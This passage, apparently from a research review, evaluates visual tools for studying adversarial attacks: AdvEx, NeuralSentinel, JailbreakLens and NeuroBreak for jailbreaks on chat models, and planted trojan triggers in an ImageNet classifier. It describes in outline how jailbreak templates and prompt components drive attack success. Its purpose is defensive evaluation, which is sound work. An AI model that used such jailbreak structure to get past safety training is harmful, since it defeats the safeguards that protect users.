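*Panda or not Panda?* (You, Tse and Zhao, 2023) points out that a side-by-side comparison is of little use when the two images look identical. Changes to black-and-white digits, however, are so visible that learners may overestimate their ability to spot an attack.

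The AdvEx tool shows single images and a whole data set for two classifiers at once. Bars give each classifier's clean and robust accuracy, and a slider sets the perturbation budget. Each classifier also has a scatterplot in which every circle represents an image. The circle's left half shows the colour of the true label and its right half the colour of the predicted label. Circles lie close together if the classifier represents their images similarly. When the user launches an attack, the circles move and some of the right halves change colour. Clicking on a circle shows the original image, the perturbation, the altered image, and the probabilities before and after the attack.

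With these views, a user can see whether failures cluster in one class and whether the other classifier resists the same attack. The scatterplot reduces the network's many features to two coordinates, so a long movement on the screen may not mean a large change in the network. You et al. average several runs of the projection to reduce random shifts, but averaging can't restore the information the projection discards.

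#### What the AdvEx study measured

Twelve people who knew basic machine learning but little about attacks took a quiz, had 30 minutes to use AdvEx, and then took a longer quiz. You et al. excluded two participants who scored below 50% on the control questions, which tested basic knowledge. The average score of the other ten rose from 65.56% to 91.05%.

These totals are hard to compare, because the control questions made up four of the nine questions in the first quiz and four of the 19 in the second. The participants clearly learned something about attacks, since their average on the material that AdvEx teaches rose from 50% to 93.33%, while their average on the control questions barely changed, from 85% to 82.5%.

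The study had no comparison group, so it can't show how much of this came from the graphics. AdvEx also includes a tutorial and written explanations, and five of the questions on taught material had already appeared in the first quiz, so participants knew some of what to look for. You et al. argue that existing tools were too limited for a fair comparison and that AdvEx is meant to supplement ordinary teaching, but a comparison group could still have received the same text without the graphics. The quiz also tested knowledge of attacks, not the ability to find the fault in a model.

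You et al. also interviewed seven experts, six of whom had taught the subject, after they had used AdvEx with two attacks and four classifiers. All seven thought it would help learners understand the effects of attacks. One concluded from the comparison that deeper networks are not necessarily more robust, although a table of accuracies would have shown the same. The experts had some difficulty distinguishing images the classifier got wrong before the attack from those it got wrong because of the attack, and one suggested displaying both the original and the current prediction.

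### Attack and defence in one tool

An engineer who has seen an attack succeed will want to know which defence would stop it. *NeuralSentinel* (Echeberria-Barrio, Gorricho and colleagues, 2024) describes a tool for testing both attacks and defences, with three views. In the first, the user loads a model and selects an attack, its settings and a defence. The second shows the original input, the altered input, the difference between them, and the model's accuracy before and after the attack. The third shows which units in the network may have contributed to the error.

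The second view also gives each attack a grade between 0 and 1 that rises with misclassification and falls with visible changes. The grade makes attacks easy to rank, but an engineer who wants to repair the model needs the two parts separately. A moderate grade could belong to an attack that makes tiny changes but rarely succeeds, or to one that often succeeds but makes obvious changes.

The third view lists units that are active much more often for one class than for the other. In one example, a unit was active for 73% of the images in the first class and 20% in the second. Like Li and colleagues' ranking, this view identifies units that distinguish the classes, whether or not the attack used them. Graphs of each unit's impact at successive steps of the attack are more useful because they can show when a unit's behaviour changed.

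Echeberria-Barrio and colleagues tried NeuralSentinel at a hackathon with 20 registered participants, who attacked and defended a model that classified medical images as cancer or no cancer. Participants had two hours for 17 challenges involving four tools, and six of the challenges concerned NeuralSentinel. In one, they had to find the attack settings that gave the highest grade. They found NeuralSentinel easy to use but wanted more time, an introduction to the basic concepts and better graphs. The researchers acknowledge that the hackathon was not a full validation. Finding the best settings for an attack also doesn't show that a person can explain why the model is vulnerable to it.

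### Parts of a prompt and errors by the judge

For language models, a display also has to help users check the automatic judge, because a misclassified reply can lead an engineer to look for a fault that doesn't exist. *JailbreakLens* (Feng, Chen and colleagues, 2024) presents a tool for analysing attacks on chat models. Pie charts show how often each combination of question and prompt template succeeded. A scatterplot groups replies by meaning and colours them by the judge's verdict, which has four levels from full refusal to full compliance. A reply whose colour differs from its neighbours' may have been misclassified, so the user can read it, correct the verdict and have the judge assess the replies again.

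The tool also divides each prompt into eight kinds of component, such as the task and the required format of the reply. Users can delete, reword or replace a component and run the model again. This is the text equivalent of removing one region of a perturbation, and it can miss interchangeable components in the same way.

To test the corrections, Feng and colleagues labelled 480 replies to 20 questions with the help of two experts. They gave the judge four labelled replies per question and extra criteria from the experts, then tested it on the other 400 replies. Its accuracy rose from 80.25% to 90.25%. This is the strongest quantitative evidence for the tool, but it concerns the judge, not the users' conclusions about the model.

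In the case study, one expert analysed attacks on GPT-3.5. He corrected some verdicts, found that success depended more on the template than on the question, and identified one kind of component as important. He then tested its importance by editing that component in a weak prompt, which made the prompt succeed more often. A diagnostic display should allow this kind of causal test. But he had worked with the developers on the tool's design and helped label the test data, so his success doesn't show that a newcomer would do as well.

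Six outside experts also tried the tool in interviews of about 90 minutes. All agreed that it made the attacks easier to evaluate and understand. But one expert's corrections to the judge's verdicts did not make the judge's next round more accurate, and that expert suggested that the tool recommend representative replies for users to correct.

### From a display to a repair

The study of NeuroBreak comes closest to testing whether a display leads to a better repair. Zhang and colleagues invited three security experts who had not worked on the tool. After a 20-minute tutorial, one explored how the model resists attacks, and another investigated why some attacks succeed. The third reviewed the process and findings.

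The second expert used a view that compares units across two sets of prompts and noticed some that pushed the model away from harmful output when attacks failed and towards it when attacks succeeded. Fine-tuning that gave these units more weight made the model more resistant to all five kinds of attack tested, but also made it refuse many more harmless requests. He then divided the units into two groups by the direction of their output vectors and found that concentrating on one group gave a better balance.

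Zhang and colleagues turned this idea into a training method and compared it with automated alternatives, one of which started from the same candidate units but treated them all equally. The expert's version gave the best overall defence while preserving the model's general ability, and both it and the equal-treatment version changed only 0.2% of the model's parameters. The comparison supports the expert's choice of units, but it is weaker evidence for the display because no experts worked on the same problem without it. The case studies and the final comparison also used the same evaluation prompts, so his choice may partly have suited those prompts.

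For some repairs, an engineer only needs to know which part of the model failed. *Debugging and Runtime Analysis of Neural Networks with VLMs* (2025) assigns each error of an image classifier either to the encoder, which extracts features from the image, or to the head, which turns the features into a label. An attack at an l-infinity budget of 8/255 made a ResNet-18 misclassify every image, and the method assigned 93.27% of the errors to the encoder. An engineer would then start with the encoder, and could check the diagnosis by retraining each part separately and repeating the attack.

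### Displays tested on known faults

None of the studies of AdvEx, NeuralSentinel, JailbreakLens and NeuroBreak tested whether users found more faults or made more repairs than a control group. A limited search of work from 2025 and 2026 found no study of an attack display that made this comparison. Some recent evaluations still rely on opinions. *NeuroViz* (2026), for example, compares a display of neural network training with six others on usability, perceived workload and perceived trust.

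Research on related problems shows that better tests are practical. In *Beyond the Traceback* (2026), 103 people each tried to repair a faulty Python program using one of three styles of error message. The researchers recorded who succeeded and how long it took, separately from what people thought of the messages. *SecCityVR* (2025) compares a virtual-reality display of software vulnerabilities with a dashboard built from the same analysis. The dashboard's users could not use the browser's search function, which kept the two tools similar but removed a feature engineers would normally have.

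*Interactive Explanations for Reinforcement-Learning Agents* (2025) compares two tools for debugging agents that learn by trial and error. Six of the eight people who used the more interactive tool revised their first hypothesis after checking it. That tool's advantage was larger in how people felt about the experience than in success scores, which is another reason to measure the two separately.

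Researchers can measure diagnosis directly by planting a fault with a known cause. In *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, Casper, Li and colleagues (2023) did this with 12 faults in an ImageNet classifier. They relabelled some training images so that, for instance, a fork anywhere in a photograph could make the network classify it as "cicada". They then used nine methods to generate pictures meant to reveal each fault's trigger. They recruited 1,000 people, divided them among ten surveys (one for each method and one with all nine combined), and asked them to choose the trigger from eight options.

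Guessing would be right 12.5% of the time. No single method raised the average above 50%, and none helped people find triggers that changed the style of the whole image. The combined display did best, but the margin was small enough to be due to chance. In a separate test, Casper and colleagues gave 16 heat-map methods images that already contained a trigger. Most struggled to highlight the trigger better than a simple edge detector did, which is another reason to be cautious about using heat maps to identify causes.

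A follow-up competition produced better tools. *The SaTML 2024 CNN Interpretability Competition* (Casper, Yun and colleagues, 2024) reports that one team set a new record on the original test. The organisers had also kept four triggers secret. Two of the five entries identified all four, two identified three, and one identified only one. The tools still could not identify style triggers.

These faults came from altered training data, not small perturbations of an input, and the people surveyed were not engineers. Planted faults may also be easier to find than natural ones because the network learns them so strongly. But the researchers knew what the faults were, so they could distinguish a correct diagnosis from a merely plausible one.

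### A report page for a sign-reading system

Suppose a car's software compresses each camera frame, passes it to a classifier, stores any sign it detects, and brakes for stop signs. The engineers have just updated the software and want a report page on attacks that hide stop signs. The system's result should come first, followed by views that help locate the cause:

| Panel | Measure | Decision it informs | How it could mislead |
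|---|---|---|---|
| System result | Share of approaches on which the car fails to brake, with a confidence interval | Whether to release the update | The test may include too few approaches or only weak attacks |
| Pipeline | Attack success rate after each step and at each distance | Which step to investigate | An average can hide the one distance at which the car still detects the sign |
| Security curve | Robust accuracy at each budget, for several attacks | Whether the classifier itself has become weaker | Gradient masking can make a fragile classifier look robust |
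| Labels | True and predicted labels before and after the attack | Which errors matter for braking | Errors from before the attack can inflate the success rate |
| Single image | Promotion and suppression in each region, over an activation map | Which regions to restore in a further test | One striking image may not be typical, and interchangeable regions may not appear |
| Units | Change in output when engineers reset a group of units | Which layers to repair | Resetting any large group may damage the network |

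Every panel should also state the test conditions and use the same colour scales before and after the update.

Suppose engineers see on the page that the car failed to brake on 4 of 100 simulated approaches to altered signs before an update, and on 18 of 100 after it. The 95% confidence intervals are 1% to 10% and 12% to 27%, so the increase is unlikely to be due to chance.

The single-image panel shows an attack suppressing "stop sign" around the letters on the sign. This makes it tempting to retrain the classifier on signs with perturbed letters. But the same picture might have appeared before the update, so it can't explain why failures rose. The pipeline panel is more useful here, because it shows that the success rate rises mainly after compression. The update changed both the compression setting and the classifier, so the engineers test every combination:

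| Classifier | Compression | Failures in 100 approaches |
|---|---|---|
| Old | Old | 4 |
| New | Old | 5 |
| Old | New | 17 |
| New | New | 18 |

The new compression setting accounts for nearly all of the increase. Restoring the old setting is a quick fix, while retraining the classifier would leave the cause in place. To compare combinations fairly, however, the engineers must rebuild the attack for each one.

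They could test the page by planting a fault like this one and asking other engineers to find it. One group would get the page and another a plain table of the same numbers. A third would get the page with an irrelevant heat map, to check whether any picture would have the same effect. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) describes an experiment with a similar control, in which people who saw uninformative heat maps predicted a classifier's decisions less well than people who saw none.

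The main results would be the share of engineers who name the right component and the share whose repair reduces failures under attacks they have not seen. The time they take and the number of unnecessary repairs also matter. If the page raised the share of correct diagnoses from 40% to 60%, the study would need about 100 people in each group to be likely to detect the difference. The AdvEx study had 12 learners. With 12 people in each group, a difference of 20 percentage points would be about one standard error and could easily arise by chance.
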